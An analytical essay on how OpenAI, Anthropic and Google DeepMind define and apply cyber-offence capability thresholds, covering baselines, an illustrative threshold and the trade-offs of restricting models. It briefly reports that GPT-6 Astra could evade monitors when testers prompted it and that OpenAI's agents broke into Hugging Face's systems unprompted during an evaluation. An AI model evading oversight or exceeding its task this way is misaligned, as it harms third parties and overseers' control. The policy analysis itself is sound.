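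The main table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for cyberattacks. Its row for new biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Anthropic covers cyber offence separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law. The framework sorts models into tiers of ability.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the summary the company publishes under the code, defines cyber offence partly as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. Its first tier covers help equivalent to publicly available resources, a baseline that moves whenever someone releases a better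 model. The second and third tiers closely follow High and Critical, although the second adds "small organizations" as a type of user.

The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* requires at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Since the capability thresholds are nearly the same in both, OpenAI probably didn't derive them from an amount of harm.

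| Threshold | Key wording | Words that need a baseline or definition | Baseline given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "existing", "bottlenecks", "reasonably hardened" | None for cyber |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many", "hardened", "novel" | None |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | "sufficient", "uplift", "high impact" | No generative AI |
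| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | – | 2023 models, for new biological weapons only |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | "significantly", "barriers" | None for the definition |

### How OpenAI classified its recent models

OpenAI began acting on its High threshold before any of its models clearly met it. On one set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In December the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

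On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

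The published evidence is strong but doesn't quite match the definition. The definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and Astra's attacks cover two, a browser and an operating system. Its results on known flaws in Chrome's V8 add evidence about one program. The definition also excludes human intervention, but experts led the tests, and OpenAI doesn't say how much they helped. OpenAI therefore had to infer that Astra could do the same to other well-defended systems. That inference is reasonable, and waiting for successful attacks on many critical systems would not have been a sensible precaution. But another company could have concluded from the same results that Astra didn't meet the definition.

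OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September despite the classification, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It restricted access only to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, which went first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, the version for everyone else refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further monitors can stop a task partway through. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

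A refusal rate, like an exploit rate, depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other filters should catch some of those that get through. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

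Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, and it took only a few weeks to strengthen Astra's safeguards and judge them sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily.

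A company can limit access to a model without having a formal threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected firms, through Project Glasswing, although its scaling policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities. A company without a published threshold can respond quickly to an unexpected ability, but outsiders can't check whether it would have to do the same next time.

### Choices that change the result

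A threshold can require an absolute ability, such as exploiting half of a set of flaws, or a gain over what people achieve without the model. Absolute ability is easier to test because nobody has to recruit and time a human comparison group. But it doesn't show whether the model makes anyone more dangerous, since a model that exploits half of a set of easy flaws adds little when any competent developer could exploit them all in an afternoon. Measuring the gain avoids this problem, but it requires data on how long people take without the model, and many of those times are missing from the baseline table.

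The gain also depends on the user. BUSBY's professionals finished exploits within a week for about 27 percent of all the flaws they tried to exploit. Suppose an AI agent working alone could exploit 60 percent of similar flaws in that time. A novice who could have exploited none would gain 60 percentage points, and a professional would gain about 33. The agent would therefore cross a 50-point threshold if the company were concerned about novices, but not if it were concerned about professionals. The agent may help a state with many professionals more by letting it work on more flaws at once, which neither figure measures.

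Whether a threshold is based on time, cost or success rate matters just as much. In the first section's example, AI made a developer eight times faster at reaching a 20 percent chance of success, but only tripled the chance of success after 40 hours. The same model would cross a threshold of fivefold improvement if it were based on speed, but not if it were based on success rate.

The choice of targets and the time budget can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold. GPT-5.5 exploited 13 percent of *ExploitGym*'s flaws with mitigations off and about 2 percent with them on, so a 10 percent threshold is meaningless unless it specifies the mitigations. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 24.9 percent in two hours and 33.7 percent in six, so whether it reaches a 30 percent threshold depends on the time limit. OpenAI tries to test models with the best available tools and almost all safety refusals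 removed, but it still treats any single test as a lower bound on capability because users may find better methods after release.

The test budget should match what the attacker could spend. A criminal who picks among thousands of little-used programs may give up on each after spending $10, while an intelligence agency might spend $1 million on one phone. Testing only with the criminal's budget would miss what the agency could do, and testing only with the agency's would overstate how useful the model is to criminals.

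### How risk can rise while each model adds little

The most important choice may be whether to compare a model with having no AI or with other available models. Suppose attackers without AI succeed in 5 percent of their attempts. Several companies then release models one after another, and each model raises the rate by 8 percentage points. Every company has promised to restrict any model that adds 10 points or more to what freely available models can do.

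| Release | Attacker's success rate | Gain over the best free model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – |
| First | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second | 21% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third | 29% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth | 37% | 8 points | 32 points |
| Fifth | 45% | 8 points | 40 points |
| Sixth | 53% | 8 points | 48 points |

Nobody breaks the promise, yet successful attacks per 1,000 attempts rise from 50 to 530. With the no-AI baseline, the second model would already have crossed the line. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and gᵢ is the gain from release i, the rate after n releases is

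pₙ = p₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

A limit on each gᵢ does not limit their sum. It also encourages frequent releases, because a company can stay under the limit by releasing a large improvement in stages instead of all at once.

Anthropic has proposed a moving comparison of this kind for a narrower purpose, rating the severity of techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique counts as severe only if it gives attackers something beyond what is widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or money they need. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program that became public in 2021. A model that identified the flaw before then would have given attackers a major advantage, but ordinary scanners can now find it, so a model that identifies it today gives them none. The comparison works well here because its purpose is to decide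 which holes in the safeguards to fix first.

It works less well as the only test for releasing a model, though there is a serious argument for using it that way. In the example, a company that withholds the sixth model prevents at most an eight-point rise, because attackers can use the fifth. The company also loses customers and influence to less careful rivals. Anthropic gives a similar reason for changing its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

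All three companies allow some comparison with rivals, but under different conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. Google DeepMind uses the no-AI baseline to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, then considers other public models when judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

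Google DeepMind's order is the most sensible of the three, provided that the company publishes both results. A fixed baseline shows how far the danger has risen, and a current one shows how much a single company can still do about it. Publishing only the comparison with the current baseline would hide the overall rise. The comparison should also use models that attackers can use. GPT-5.5 with its filters on made no progress on any *ExploitGym* task, so its unfiltered score is a weak reason for releasing another model without filters.

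### An example threshold

The following threshold is an illustration. No company uses it, and its human baseline is invented. It concerns people who turn newly published patches into exploits, because both tests and attack counts suggest AI is already having an effect there.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Target class | Widely used server programs and operating systems, in versions less than a year old, with normal mitigations on |
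| Flaws | 60 flaws published after the model's training data ends, which professional exploit developers judged worth pursuing |
| Starting information | Source code, the patch and the public description, but no trigger input |
| Human help | None once the test starts |
| Budget | $1,000 of computing per flaw, including failed attempts, within seven days |
| Attempts | Up to five per flaw |
| Success | The exploit works on at least nine of ten fresh machines |
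| Human baseline | Professionals without generative AI exploit 25 percent of the same flaws in seven days |
| Required success rate | 50 percent |
| Margin for error | The threshold counts as reached unless the 95 percent confidence interval lies wholly below 50 percent |

The required rate is twice the human rate, so anyone able to start the agent could do better in a week than a professional without AI. Choosing twice rather than three times is a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be derived from the baselines. The $1,000 budget matches the cost of using GLM 5.3 to build an exploit for one Firefox release. A professional's week would cost about $4,000 at Ablon and Bogart's daily rate.

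The invented 25 percent is close to BUSBY's 27 percent, but BUSBY's targets are too old, so a real evaluator would have to measure the human rate. Giving professionals a week on each of the 60 flaws would cost about $240,000 in labour. Timing them on only 20 would cost about $80,000, but if they exploited five, the 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate would run from 9 to 49 percent, so a threshold of twice the human rate could fall anywhere from 17 to 98 percent. It is therefore better to set the threshold once from the baseline than to recalculate it with every new human result.

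Suppose a model, A, exploits 12 of the 60 flaws, or 20 percent, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 32 percent. The whole interval is below the 50 percent threshold, so Model A is below the threshold. Suppose another model, B, exploits 25, or 42 percent, with an interval of about 29 to 55 percent. Its measured rate is also below 50 percent, but the test can't rule out a true rate above that. Under the margin rule, Model B therefore counts as having reached the threshold, and its developer would have to apply the stronger safeguards.

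In practice, the rule applies to any model that exploits at least 22 of the 60 flaws (37 percent). A larger test would narrow the margin between this cutoff and the threshold. With 240 flaws, a model could exploit up to 104 (43 percent) and still count as below the threshold. Model B would probably pass that test with no change in ability, if it exploited about 100. A developer who thinks the margin is too cautious can therefore pay for a larger test instead of arguing for a weaker rule.

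Model A isn't safe indefinitely. Suppose its successors follow AISI's earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. On the time-horizon curve with b = 1, the odds of success double each time the horizon does. A model at 20 percent has odds of one to four, so its successors would reach 50 percent after two doublings, or a little over nine months. If Model A's true rate is at the top of its interval, its successors would reach 50 percent in about five months. The developer should therefore schedule the next test within five months, and sooner if users find a much better way to run Model A itself.

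Suppose that a week before Model B's release, someone else published an open-weight model that exploits 35 percent of the flaws. Under the moving comparison, Model B's gain over freely available models would shrink to seven points, although an attacker could do as much with Model B as before.

### Whether to act before the line

Model B's developer has to restrict a model that may well be below the threshold. The case for doing so begins with what the two possible mistakes cost. Let q be the chance that the model has really crossed, H the harm from releasing it without safeguards if it has, and C the cost of restricting it needlessly. Restricting is better on average when

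q > C / (C + H)

If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is about a 10 percent chance that Model B's true rate is at least 50 percent. If H is 20 times C, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 5 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, including Model B. If H is only five times C, the cut-off rises to about 17 percent, and the developer should release Model B without restrictions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of H or C, so people who agree about the test results can still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

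Safeguards also take time to build, and some harm can't be undone. A company can add filters to a model on its own servers after release, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Models can also do harm before release. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no one had told them to target the company. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, meant to flag a model that could reach the main threshold before its next full assessment. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

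One objection is that this makes the alert level the real threshold. Companies would then restrict models because of weak tests rather than dangerous abilities, and the public might stop taking the warnings seriously. Separating preparation from restriction partly answers this objection, because at the alert level a developer can secure the model, test its filters and arrange access for defenders without yet refusing ordinary customers. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Developers should also report "reached" and "not ruled out" separately, as OpenAI did with Astra, so that others can later check how often early action was needed.

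### What restrictions cost defenders

Attackers and the people who fix flaws use the same skills to find them, so restricting a model also slows repairs. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. The safeguards can pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same warning.

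Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 91.5 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop about 92 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one. The filter may still be worthwhile if a single successful attack does enough damage, but its refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't measure how many legitimate requests it blocks.

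Restrictions also affect defenders and attackers unequally. A hospital's security team will probably obey the rules of a restricted programme, while a criminal can download an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief "window" to find and fix weaknesses before strong attack capabilities become widespread. On this view, defenders lose some of their advantage with every month of delay.

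Companies reply that they can give trusted defenders access first, as with Daybreak Blue and Glasswing. This helps large firms more than the volunteer who maintains a small program alone and may never hear of such a scheme. But lack of access isn't always what delays repairs. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed in open-source projects by late May were still unpatched, and giving more people the model would have added to the backlog unless they also wrote and checked patches.

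The benefit of a restriction is also temporary. AISI found that two open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for exploit-building, restricting a model gives defenders a few months, and the value of the restriction depends on how many important flaws they fix in that time. A restriction that comes with early access for defenders and money for patching is therefore much easier to justify than one that only withholds the model. Google DeepMind makes a related trade-off in its security rules. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of cyber-capable models, partly because automated defence could limit the damage and stricter security would slow innovation.

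### When to renew a baseline

Some parts of a threshold go out of date, but the no-AI reference should stay fixed, as it does when OpenAI uses 2021 tools as its reference for biology. Updating it to include newer models would make the comparison shift again. The reference may also become impossible to remeasure. If nearly all professionals come to use AI every day, those asked to work without it for a week would be out of practice. Evaluators should therefore collect human times without AI soon and keep the full records, including failures.

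Evaluators need to replace the flaws often, because a model may remember the answers once they have entered its training data, as Astra may have done on ExploitBench. They also need new tasks when the software gains a major mitigation, or when the best models pass nearly everything. To keep old and new scores comparable, they should run at least one older model on both sets of tasks and time a few people on the new one. If the older model scores 40 percent on the old set and 20 percent on the new one, the new set is harder, and a newer model's 30 percent on it may be an improvement.

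If computing becomes cheaper, a fixed budget of $1,000 also pays for more attempts, so the same model could be below the threshold in January and above it in December. The developer should rerun the test on its released models whenever prices fall sharply or a much better agent tool appears.

Fixed review dates are a useful backstop but a poor main rule for when to reassess models. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Models could then pass both the alert level and the threshold itself between annual reviews.
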